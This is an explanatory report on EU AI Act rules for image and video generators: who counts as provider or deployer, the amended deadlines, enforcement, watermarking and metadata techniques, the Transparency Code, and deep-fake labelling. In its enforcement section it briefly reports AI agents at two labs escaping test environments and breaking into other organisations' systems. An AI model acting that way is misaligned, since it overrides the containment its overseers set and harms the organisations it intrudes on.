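# EU AI Act duties on transparency, bias and copyright for image and video generators, and how far they reach research

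## What the AI Act regulates, who is responsible and since when

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and governs the sale, supply and use of AI in all member states. Its rules are stricter for riskier uses. It bans a short list of practices, sets heavy requirements for a longer list of "high-risk" uses (in hiring, education and policing, among others), and for some other systems requires only disclosure that AI is being used. Image and video generators are usually subject only to these transparency duties, which are in Article 50. A separate chapter covers the large models on which many generators run.

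The Act assigns each duty to a person or organisation in a particular role, and no rule applies to "image generators" as such. Who owes which duty depends on whether the generator is a model or a system, and then on what the organisation did with it.

### Models and systems

When a company trains a network to turn text into pictures, the file of trained weights is an AI model. Nobody can do much with it without writing software around it. If the company then builds a website where people type a description and get a picture back, that website, with the model inside it, is an AI system.

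The duty to put a machine-readable mark in generated content applies to AI systems, while the duties to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data apply only to general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than a certain amount of compute. In its non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the Commission confirms that Article 50, which contains the marking duty, does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, although a company that makes both the model and the system may build the marking into the model.

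The company in the example makes both the model and the system, so if the model counts as general-purpose, the company has the duties for both. Keeping the weights secret doesn't exempt it from the model duties, because under recital 97 of the Act a model counts as placed on the market once its maker offers a system built on it.

If a start-up rents access to the same model and launches a picture app under its own brand, it is the provider of the app and must ensure that the pictures are marked. The company that trained the model remains responsible for the copyright policy and the training summary. If the start-up instead modifies another company's finished generator with new training data and puts it into service under its own name, the Commission regards the start-up as the provider of a new system. The original company remains responsible for the original system.

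### Providers and deployers

A provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or, for a system, puts it into service under its own name or trademark. This applies whether the system or model is paid or free.

"Placing on the market" means making a system or general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or starting to use it oneself, in the EU and for its intended purpose. This doesn't require commercial activity, so a university that builds an image generator and runs it only for its own communications office is still a provider. The Commission gives a similar example of a public authority with an in-house chatbot. Under the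 Act's definition, a model on its own can't be "put into service", so the general-purpose duties apply only once someone places it on the market.

A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Authority means responsibility for deciding whether and how to use the system, and does not require technical control over it. Employees who act on their employer's instructions and under its control are not separate deployers. An organisation also remains the deployer when it brings in freelancers to work on its behalf. A client who commissions an advertisement but has no say over whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer.

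The Commission's examples of employers are commercial, such as an advertising company and its animators. The same reasoning applies easily to a university whose press officer or research assistant generates images on the job. The university is the deployer and is responsible for any label the image needs. The reasoning fits a professor slightly less well, because she chooses her own tools and research questions and hardly acts on instructions. But she normally uses the system as a member of the university and in its name, so the duty most sensibly falls on the university. By contrast, the Commission lists AI-written homework among the personal uses that create no deployer duties for students.

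An organisation can be both provider and deployer. A company that builds a generator in-house and then makes deep fakes with it must mark them in its role as provider and label them in its role as deployer. Deep fakes are AI-made images, audio or video of people, places or events that would wrongly seem authentic.

The duties apply to a provider anywhere in the world that offers its system on the EU market, and they can apply to one that does not if people in the EU use the system's output. For providers that stay off the EU market, the Commission says that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use downstream should not be enough by itself. Deployers outside the EU are covered if they themselves foresee that the output will circulate in the EU, and the Commission counts posting a deep fake on the open internet as foreseeing it. That is a wide reading. Taken literally, it means that a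 Canadian laboratory that puts a demonstration deep fake on its public website has a labelling duty under EU law, unless it falls under the Act's exclusion for scientific research, the scope of which is disputed. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle such points with authority.

The main duties in this area fall as follows.

| Duty | Article | Who must comply | Applies from |
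|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable mark in generated images and video | 50(2) | Provider of the system | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| Visible label on deep fakes | 50(4) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Copyright policy | 53(1)(c) | Provider of the general-purpose model | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
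| Public summary of training content | 53(1)(d) | Provider of the general-purpose model | Same dates as the copyright policy |
| Quality rules for training and test data, including checks for bias | 10 | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |

An ordinary image generator is not a high-risk system, so the data-quality rules, the only ones in the table that deal with bias, will rarely apply to it.

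### How the dates came about

The Act as passed in 2024 had a general start date of 2 August 2026, with some parts starting earlier and the rules for AI inside regulated products a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI or the Omnibus, has since moved several of these dates. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. The text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The legislators cite the approaching date as the reason for the quick entry into force.

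The main reason for the Omnibus was delay in preparing for the high-risk rules. The technical standards that would give companies a practical way to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and the bodies that assess conformity. The Omnibus moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only after a significant change in design. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

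Generators got much less extra time. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had four more months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking output. The legislators wrote in the preamble that this would let providers adapt "without disrupting the market". Generators launched on or after 2 August had no grace period, and neither did deployers who publish deep fakes. Since 2 December, the marking duty has applied to both old and new systems.

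The duties for general-purpose models kept their original start date of 2 August 2025. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's note for clients, emphasizes this, presumably because news of a "delay" could lead model providers to think they had more time. The Omnibus also did not change the later date for older models, 2 August 2027, which was set in the 2024 text.

The Omnibus also loosened the duty on providers and deployers to teach their staff about AI, and in a new Article 4a it widened the permission to process sensitive personal data when looking for bias. It added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers systems made for the purpose, systems that foreseeably and reproducibly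 produce such material because they lack reasonable safeguards, and anyone who uses a system to make it.

### Who enforces, and with what fines

Only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, enforces the duties on general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. During that year it could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now do all three, and can also demand documents and access to a model for evaluation.

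National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor handles those that EU institutions use. But the Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive competence over most systems whose provider, or another company in the provider's group, also developed the general-purpose model they use, and over systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. This competence covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group.

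The company with the picture website therefore answers to the AI Office for its marks. The start-up with the branded app answers to a national authority, as does a university that makes a deep fake on the picture website and publishes it without a label. The same picture can therefore fall to the AI Office if the mark is missing and to, say, a Dutch authority if the label is missing. A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. The Office can inspect premises, order access to a system, and accept binding commitments from a company instead of making a finding against it. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that does not cooperate.

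The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For banned practices, including the new ban on intimate images, it is €35 million or 7% (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). For small and medium-sized firms the cap is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €600,000 for leaving out marks. The Omnibus extended this lower cap to "small mid-caps", except for banned practices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes small mid-caps as firms too big to count as small or medium-sized, with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

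The reduced caps for small firms in Article 99 do not apply to fines on providers of general-purpose models, which fall under Article 101. That article sets the same cap of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with no reduction for small firms. A start-up that trains its own general-purpose image model could in principle be fined up to €15 million for lacking a copyright policy, though the Commission must keep any fine proportionate. Article 99 lets each member state decide whether and how far public bodies, which include many universities, can be fined.

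### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, the Office now expects them to have signed the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or to meet its three chapters in some other way. One chapter covers copyright, so the requests probably bear on the copyright duties, but they are general questions, not accusations. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the Office also went through the copyright chapter with the Code's signatories in July, including what they publish about their web crawlers. The Office has since opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

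The case closest to formal proceedings concerns something else. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, and the Commission wrote to both companies for details. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, formal investigations could open in December or January, but on 4 December a spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. Marks, labels and copyright play no part in it. (It does bear on research, since the incidents happened during internal testing and lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far.)

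No investigation or fine under Article 50, or over a copyright policy or training summary, had become public by 6 December 2026. This is weak evidence of how strict enforcement will be, because the marking duty had applied to older generators for only four days, and the Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Enforcement of the labelling duty, the one most likely to concern a university, depends mainly on national authorities, and some member states may still have to appoint and fund theirs properly.

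## Machine-readable marks in generated images and video

Article 50(2) requires the provider of a system that generates or manipulates images, video, audio or text to put a machine-readable mark in the output, which software can find and read. The provider must also make sure that people can detect from the output that AI made or altered it. The deployer remains responsible for visible labels.

### Which outputs need a mark, and how good it must be

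In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission defines an image as any static visual content that people can see and a video as a time-based sequence of images. If a video has sound, the provider must mark the soundtrack too. Virtual reality counts as video. The mesh or point cloud that software uses to build a 3-D scene needs no mark, but the finished 3-D picture does.

The marking duty also covers pictures made only partly by AI, such as a photograph in which a system has swapped one face for another, or a collage of AI-made and hand-made parts. It does not cover icon-sized graphics, frames that ordinary software renders from existing data, or output that one machine sends to another and no person sees.

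A provider must both mark its output and make the mark detectable by others. A company that watermarks every picture but keeps the detector to itself has not complied, because anyone likely to come across the pictures must be able to check them and get an answer in plain language. Article 50(5) adds that people must get this information at the latest when they are first exposed to the content. A hidden watermark could never satisfy that requirement if it were read literally, so the Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when somebody opens the detection tool to verify a piece of content. This makes the duty workable, but a mark then helps only people who already have doubts or whose platform checks for them.

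Marking and detection together must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. A solution is effective if it lets people tell the system's output from other content. It is reliable if it does so accurately under normal conditions for everything the system can produce, and robust if it still does so after ordinary changes to the file and after deliberate attacks. It is interoperable if it works across companies and products, whichever technique each uses.

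Providers must pass the tests "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of the type of content, the costs and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a small firm is not excused because it lacks the engineers to use a technique that is on the market, and no firm has to use a technique that nobody has developed yet. Cost can excuse a provider from a particular technique only in narrow cases, where marking would do little to protect anyone from deception. The Commission gives the example of a generator built into a car's navigation system, for which metadata alone is enough if the output cannot leave the car.

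### How the techniques work

An image file holds pixels and metadata, which is text about the picture. A generator can state in the metadata that AI made the picture, but anyone can edit or delete a plain note. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, therefore publishes a standard for signed metadata. The generator computes a short digest of the file, adds a statement of where the file came from, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the statement and whether the file has changed since. Video files can carry the same kind of record.

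Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), of the company Original Pictures Technologies, stress in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that the link between statement and picture lasts only while the file's bytes stay the same. Recompressing, resizing or screenshotting the picture, or uploading it to a platform, strips the record or invalidates the signature. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) report in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that social media platforms often delete metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

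An invisible watermark is part of the pixels, so it stays with the picture when someone saves it to a new file. In most recent systems, developers train two neural networks together. The encoder changes the pixels very slightly to embed a short message, a string of zeros and ones, and the decoder tries to read the message back. During training, the developers distort the pictures between the two networks so that the networks learn a pattern that survives these distortions. InvisMark, a system for high-resolution generated images, reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a standard measure of how close the marked picture is to the original) of about 51 decibels, which is a typical change of 0.7 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

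A provider can also build the mark into the generation process. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step. The provider can put a pattern in the initial noise, or retrain the model's last stage so that every picture comes out marked. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) rates these methods as more secure and resilient than adding a watermark afterwards, though they cannot mark a picture that already exists.

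Video is harder to watermark than still images because codecs such as H.264 store most frames as differences from their neighbours and round off fine detail, including faint watermarks. Video Seal, one of the few openly available systems, includes video codecs among the distortions used in training. It also spreads the mark over time, so that the watermark encoder need not process every high-resolution frame. Independent evidence is limited. Kazempourradi and colleagues point to a single dedicated video benchmark, which covers four methods and only generated clips.

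To fingerprint a generated image, the provider computes a compact code from its visual content and stores the code, leaving the image unchanged. To check a suspicious picture later, the provider computes its code and looks for a near match. This can still work after a watermark is lost, but it requires a database, and each added entry increases the chance of a false match. Kazempourradi and colleagues set their fingerprints to accept one false match in ten million comparisons. At that setting, the best fingerprint recognised 75.5% of altered images, and the best one licensed for commercial use recognised 65.0%. At that rate of false matches, a provider with ten million stored codes could expect about one false match for every picture checked.

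A log records what the system has produced. Logging works well for text, but a log that holds only digests of image files cannot match an image once a single byte of its file has changed, so for images the provider also needs fingerprints.

| Technique | After recompression | After cropping | After a screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Signature fails, and the record is often gone | Signature fails, unless the editing program adds a new signed record | Gone |
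| Invisible watermark | Usually readable with some errors, unless compression is heavy | Readable if enough of the pattern remains | Often readable with some errors |
| Fingerprint | Usually still matches | Match weakens as more of the picture is missing | Often still matches |
| Log of exact file digests | No match | No match | No match |

### One picture from prompt to detection result

Suppose the company with the picture website generates an image of a flooded town hall. Its system first embeds a watermark carrying a 32-bit message, the length used by the published Watermark Anything Model. Every picture from the website carries the same 32 bits. The system attaches the signed metadata second because the signature has to cover the final pixels. Watermarking can also change an image's fingerprint. When Kazempourradi and colleagues watermarked images, the code under ISCC, an open fingerprint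 standard, changed by more than the match threshold for 62.0% of them. A provider that stores the fingerprint of the unmarked picture may therefore not recognise its own output.

Suppose someone posts the picture, another person takes a screenshot of it, and a journalist uploads the screenshot to the website's detector. The screenshot lacks the original metadata, but the decoder reads 32 bits from the pixels, and 31 of them match the website's message.

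The decoder returns 32 bits for any picture, marked or not, so the detector needs a threshold to determine whether 31 matching bits are enough. If an unmarked photo yields random bits, each has an even chance of matching the watermark. Of the 2^32 possible strings (about 4.3 billion), one matches in all 32 places, 32 match in exactly 31 and 496 match in exactly 30. An unmarked photo therefore has a 529 in 4.3 billion chance, or about one in eight million, of matching in 30 or more places. For 29 or more, the chance is about one in 780,000. Kazempourradi and colleagues choose the lowest threshold that keeps this chance at or below one in a million, which here is 30. The journalist's screenshot passes, and the tool reports that it found the website's watermark. If further cropping and compression had left only 28 matching bits, the tool would have reported nothing, although AI made the picture.

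A longer message can still be detected after more damage. InvisMark carries 256 bits, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 167 matching bits. The detector can therefore accept 89 wrong bits, about a third of the message, compared with two in the 32-bit version. However, the encoder has to hide more information in the same pixels.

All this assumes that unmarked pictures give random bits, and real detectors can do much worse. TrustMark, another published system, has a built-in detector that uses an error-correcting code to decide whether a mark is present, without knowing which message to look for. In the benchmark, it reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. Kazempourradi and colleagues conclude that a verifier should test for the message it expects. Neither Article 50(2) nor the Commission's guidelines set a maximum error rate, so a provider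 has to decide what counts as reliable and be ready to defend the choice.

### What the Transparency Code adds

Most large providers will work from the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), known as the Transparency Code. Six independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Section 1 is for providers. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must carry out every measure worded with "will", while those worded with "encouraged" or "may" are optional.

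The main commitment is to mark images and video in two layers, with signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The drafters say no single technique yet passes all four tests for content that can circulate online. A signatory may switch to one technique later if it can prove to the authorities that the result is at least as good. Signatories may add fingerprints and logs, but these are never enough alone. Signatories must also try to preserve metadata already in a picture when a user uploads it for editing. They must forbid users to tamper with that metadata, though open-source developers need only advise against it, and they must not market tools for getting round the marks.

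Each signatory must offer a free detection tool, as a public specification, a program or an online service. The tool must be open to the general public if the public may see the content. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use, but researchers, educational institutions, journalists, fact-checkers and authorities always get unlimited free access. The tool must report which technique produced the result, give users a signed copy of the result on request, and delete uploaded content immediately.

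The two layers together must withstand recompression, screenshots, cropping, rotation and even printing and scanning, "to the extent technically feasible". Signatories must also assess resistance to deliberate attack. The Code sets no pass mark for these tests, which signatories run before launch and regularly afterwards, using their own benchmarks until the AI Office endorses common ones.

Interoperability is being phased in because only signed metadata has an established common standard. According to Kazempourradi and colleagues, the C2PA's list of approved ways to look up a lost record held 44 watermarks on 16 September 2026. Someone who doesn't know which generator made a picture won't know which detector to use. By 2 February 2027 signatories must have at least one remedy in place. They can support a standard method for passing a query to the right detector, add a publicly readable "signpost"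 that names the detector, join a shared detector open to any signatory, or adopt a comparable measure.

The optional measures include richer metadata, such as the name of the system and the time of generation. IPTC (2026), which maintains metadata standards for news photographs, reads the metadata measure as a reference to the C2PA standard and a related one. Signatories may also offer a button for adding a visible label, or forensic tools that look for traces of AI in unmarked pictures. The drafters did not consider such tools mature enough to be mandatory.

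*Watermarking* (2026), a paper on auditing marks, reports that on 8 July 2026 the Commission found that the Code adequately covers Article 50(2), (4) and (5), and that the AI Board, which represents the member states, reached the same conclusion a day later. Providers can therefore rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, although its drafters state in the text that adherence is not conclusive evidence. The Commission plans to focus enforcement against signatories on whether they keep to the Code.

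The European Commission says in its questions and answers on the Code that the Code imposes no obligations beyond the Act. However, the guidelines allow a single technique if it passes the four tests, while the Code currently requires two. These positions are consistent only if the drafters are right that no single technique passes. A provider that does not sign the Code and uses only a watermark may try to show that the watermark passes on its own, but it will have to produce the evidence.

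By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed Section 1. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Black Forest Labs, Bria.ai, Getty Images, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Synthesia, which together make many of the best-known image and video generators. It does not include Adobe, Midjourney, Runway, Stability AI or xAI. Article 50(2) still binds these companies, and a company that has not signed may still mark its output. Adobe, for example, already used signed metadata with fingerprints in 2025, as Rijsbosch and colleagues note.

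### Exceptions

Article 50(2) exempts systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. It also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. The editing exemption applies to each picture separately, so if a photo editor can both sharpen a portrait and replace the face, its provider must mark the second result but not the first.

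The European Commission's list of edits that need no mark includes minor cropping, colour correction, noise reduction, removing red-eye or dust spots, and blurring faces. Its list of changes that require a mark includes face replacement, altering a person's body shape or skin colour, realistic video of events that never happened, and adding or removing people or objects in a way that changes the meaning. The lists do not settle some cases well. Converting a black-and-white photograph to colour is exempt, although the system has to choose a skin tone for everyone in it. Filling in pixels to fit a new aspect ratio is also exempt, although it can mean inventing scenery. In such cases, the Commission's general criterion, whether the change affects meaning, style or intent, is a better guide than the examples.

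Under a separate entry for medical imaging, technical processing or reconstruction of images within a medical device needs no mark, and neither do the boxes, contours and heatmaps that such a device draws on a scan. The wording covers the processing of a patient's real scan and would be hard to extend to a generator that produces chest X-rays of patients who do not exist.

The guidelines also provide some relief that is not in the Article's list of exceptions. In closed production of films, animation, games or advertising, only the final output needs a mark, so a studio can leave its draft backgrounds unmarked. The provider of a general-purpose generator cannot tell which images a customer will treat as final, so it will probably mark them all.

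Purely technical output for in-house use, such as engineering designs, also needs no mark if only a limited, pre-defined group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations may see it and safeguards such as access controls keep it from leaving. The Commission bases this exception on proportionality. Its guidelines also let providers omit marks in video games and virtual reality where the system generates content in real time, nobody records it, marking is not technically feasible and users know that AI is involved. The guidelines do not bind courts, so relying on these allowances is less secure than relying on the text of Article 50(2).

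### Can marking do what the law wants?

The Commission says the aim is to let people "distinguish AI-generated or manipulated content from other content". Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and adequate labelling of deep fakes in 8%. They accepted only labels inside the picture itself, which is stricter than the Act's wording and may partly explain the 8%. They did not set out to measure compliance, since the duty did not yet apply. Nobody seems to have repeated the audit since August 2026, so the results don't show how common marking and labelling are now.

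They attribute the low figures to many customers wanting pictures with no sign of AI in them. Large developers do have one motive of their own for marking, because models get worse when they train on AI output. The more recent *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes marking as limited but growing, and as most common for images. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tested 200 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 that users had shared on X. It found SynthID, Google's watermark, in 36 of them and in none of the non-AI images. The share is low because OpenAI introduced the mark gradually, so it does not measure how well the mark survives. The mark first appeared in pictures from 25 April 2026. The older, unmarked pictures are still in circulation and will stay unmarked whatever later rules require.

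Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 25 configurations of image watermarks and 7 of video watermarks against routine processing, and rated PixelSeal as the best balance of quality and robustness for both. In a separate experiment, they put watermarks and fingerprints through the same attacks. Together, the two methods recognised 69% of the image copies, and the Code makes only one of them mandatory. They also found that the same watermark can yield different bits on different types of processor, because the processors convert colours differently, so a provider's laboratory result may not hold on a reader's phone.

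Deliberate removal is a harder problem. The same literature review includes a proof that a determined attacker can remove invisible watermarks from pixels, and experiments in which evading a detector did less visible damage than ordinary compression. People who run open-weight models on their own computers may be able to avoid marks altogether. Marks will therefore mostly identify material from people who did not try to hide anything. That is still useful, since much misleading material probably spreads through people who pass on a picture without knowing its origin. But the journalist can learn almost nothing about whether a picture is real from a result of "no mark found".

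Another objection is that Article 50 does not require providers to test marks under a shared protocol, let an independent body audit them, or allow detection through interfaces the providers do not control. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) raises this about text and warns that marking could become a "compliance ritual". The objection also applies to images. *AI Watermarking* notes, for instance, that Google and Meta have published watermarking methods and code, but that it is unclear how closely these match what the companies use. The Code partly answers the objection, because signatories must document their tests for the authorities and give independent researchers free, unlimited access to the detector. Researchers can then measure false alarms and how well marks survive, but they cannot say whether a provider has failed because nobody has set a threshold.

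The European Commission answers doubts about robustness by saying that the duty follows the state of the art, meaning consolidated findings that practitioners accept as good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. Providers must adapt their marks as the technology improves, but they do not have to supply a watermark that cannot be removed. This reading of Article 50(2) is convincing, because the words "as far as this is technically feasible" would be pointless if the legislators had expected perfection. A proof that perfect watermarks are impossible does not excuse providers from using watermarks at all.

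The effect of these marks depends heavily on people the marking duty does not cover. Article 50(2) does not stop platforms from stripping metadata on upload. The Commission only encourages platforms to preserve the marks, though it adds that very large platforms can use them to meet their separate duties to assess and reduce disinformation risks under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

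## Visible labels on deep fakes

People detect a machine-readable mark only if they check for it. Article 50(4) therefore also requires deployers who generate or alter an image, video or audio recording that amounts to a deep fake to disclose that AI made or changed it. The provider's hidden mark does not satisfy this duty. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects a label that people can see or hear without using a special tool or searching for it.

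Article 50(5) requires notice by the time of first exposure, a deadline that applies more literally to labels than to marks. The notice must be clear and distinguishable. The Commission requires it for every new viewer, so a notice at the start of a video is not enough if people can be expected to tune in halfway. A line in the terms of use doesn't count, because people often don't read them.

Deployers do not have to label a deep fake when the law authorises its use to investigate crime. Deep fakes generated before 2 August 2026 do not have to be labelled retroactively, though the Commission encourages people who still circulate them to add a label. Data protection law, copyright, advertising law and the rights of the person shown still apply to labelled deep fakes.

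### The four-part test

Article 3(60) of the Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission divides this definition into four criteria, and content must meet all of them.

The content must closely resemble its subject but need not be identical. The deployer has to compare the two objectively, looking at how far the content reproduces the subject's distinctive features.

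The subject of a deep fake must be "existing", which the Commission reads to include any person, place or event that could plausibly exist or have existed. A photorealistic portrait of a woman who never lived can therefore be a deep fake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower cannot, because the scene is plainly impossible and misleads nobody. The Commission justifies this reading by the purpose of the rule, since invented but believable content can deceive people badly. The wording gives it less support. If "existing" covers everything that could exist, it excludes little beyond fantasy, which would rarely pass for authentic anyway. A court might require an identifiable original, but until one does, a deployer who leaves invented but realistic people unlabelled is relying on a reading that the Commission rejects.

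The subject must also belong to one of the listed categories, but these cover nearly everything a camera could record. "Persons" includes voices and behaviour, "entities" means animals and other living things, and "objects" includes buildings, artworks and consumer goods.

Most hard cases depend on whether the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Authenticity concerns where the content came from, such as whether a real person stood in front of a camera, while truthfulness concerns whether what it shows is correct. A false appearance of either is enough to meet this test, even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. The Commission considers the content as a whole, including its message, where it appears and what its audience expects. Photorealism makes content more likely to count as a deep fake but is not decisive.

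The relevant audience is whoever the deployer can reasonably foresee, not an "average person". If children or people who know little about AI will probably see a picture, it may count as a deep fake even if only they would take it for real. A company that shows a video only in its staff newsletter does not have to consider how the general public would see it.

Small edits usually fall outside the definition of a deep fake, just as they don't need a mark. The Commission gives the example of removing a passer-by. The Commission is stricter about journalism, where substantial changes to the background of a news photograph may affect whether readers can trust it.

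### Three cases from the guidelines

The Commission lists its examples mostly without reasons, but the four criteria account for them.

In the first example, the presenter of a science programme talks about retreating glaciers in the mountains, while an AI-manipulated animation in the background shows the ice shrinking from its historical extent to its present one. The animation resembles real glaciers, but it is not a deep fake, because the retreat did happen and viewers of a science programme know that nobody filmed decades of melting in a few seconds. The provider of the animation tool may still have to mark the output, because the marking duty does not depend on whether anyone could be misled. The Commission expects inauthentic depictions of places and events in documentaries to count as deep fakes, so the programme would probably need a label for a generated view of the valley in 1900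 that looked like archive film.

In another example, a company shows its employees a video in which a realistic avatar of the chief executive congratulates them on the year's results. The video is a deep fake because it falsely appears authentic, and employees would think the executive had recorded the message. This is true even if the company means well, the results are correct and the executive agreed to the video.

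In advertising, an AI-generated picture of a product is a deep fake if it can mislead people about how the product looks or works, for instance by making it more attractive than it is. A picture of a real car against a generated landscape is not a deep fake, as long as the advertisement does not mislead people about the car. The law firm Philip Lee lists a photograph of an empty flat that AI has furnished among the pictures that need a label. This seems right, because people looking for a flat judge it from the photograph, and furniture can make the rooms look larger or hide their defects.

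### Art, satire and fiction

Deployers must still disclose deep fakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor can carry the notice in its opening credits. Under the Transparency Code, a gallery can put it on the ticket or in the exhibition leaflet. People must receive the notice by the time they first encounter the deep fake.

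The European Commission reads "evidently" strictly because the rule allows some risk of deception to protect freedom of expression and the arts. The audience must be able to recognise the kind of work from its style, where it appears or what people expect there. A manipulated picture that clearly mocks a politician's decisions qualifies, but a realistic AI-generated video of Holocaust scenes on social media does not, nor does a teleshopping film in which simulated customers demonstrate a product.

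Many works both inform and entertain. The Commission always treats these as informative, so the deployer must use the ordinary label. This makes sense because the lighter rule works only if viewers already know they are not watching a record of events. People who watch to learn something may take each scene as evidence, and a line in the credits does not tell them which scenes AI made. Without the Commission's rule, a publisher could also avoid the ordinary label by adding a little irony to the news.

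### Reviewed text and reviewed pictures

Article 50(4) also requires a label on AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Under an exception that does not apply to images or video, the publisher can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for its publication.

The Commission expects a reviewer with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and check the facts, so correcting the grammar is not enough. If someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies. The responsible person or office should also publish their contact details.

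In one of the Commission's examples, an academic blog post altered by AI needs no label because colleagues have reviewed it and the research centre holds editorial responsibility. But if a realistic AI-generated photograph of a flooded laboratory appeared above the post and counted as a deep fake, it would need a label even if the same colleagues had checked it just as carefully.

The duty is also narrower for text. As the outlet Tech Policy Press notes, AI-written text does not qualify as a deep fake. It needs a label only if it is published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. An AI-written memo on a company's internal network therefore needs no label, but an avatar of the chief executive on the same network does.

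The Commission does not explain why the legislators treated pictures more strictly than text. One possible defence, though only partly convincing, is that review can remove the main risk of AI-written text, which is that nobody has checked its claims. People who mistake a generated picture for a recording are still mistaken after someone has reviewed it. But readers can be just as mistaken about who wrote an article. In practice, the exception lets news organisations use AI more freely for text than for realistic pictures.

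### The EU icon and where it goes

Section 2 of the Transparency Code describes an acceptable label. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026. The Commission expects deployers who have not signed to compare their own measures with the Code's.

The label must show the capital letters "AI" as its main element, unless national language law requires another abbreviation. The EU offers a free icon in three versions. One adds the word "generated", for content made entirely by AI, and another "modified", for authentic material that AI has changed. The third has only the letters, and deployers can add their own text or an interactive layer with more detail. In user tests in several member states, people found the versions with a word easier to notice and understand. Deployers may use their own label if it follows the same rules.

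For images and video, the main rules on placement are these:

- People must be able to recognise the label at once, without clicking on anything.
- The label must normally be inside the picture, or appear to be, in a place that nothing else covers, such as the top right corner.
- A video must show the label at the beginning, again after interruptions such as advertising breaks, and at regular intervals where possible. The Code recommends showing it throughout.
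- A spoken notice may be added to a visible label on a video but may not replace it.
- For videos used only inside an organisation, such as the chief executive's greeting, the notice may appear in the user interface or in the room, provided that people see it beforehand.

Signatories must also document their labelling practices and correct substantiated errors without undue delay. The Code encourages them to say which part of a picture AI has changed, but does not require it. During the drafting, researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argued that the proposed label served mainly as a warning and did not tell people how AI had been used. The words "generated" and "modified" only partly address this criticism, since "modified" can mean that a face was swapped or that furniture was added to a room.

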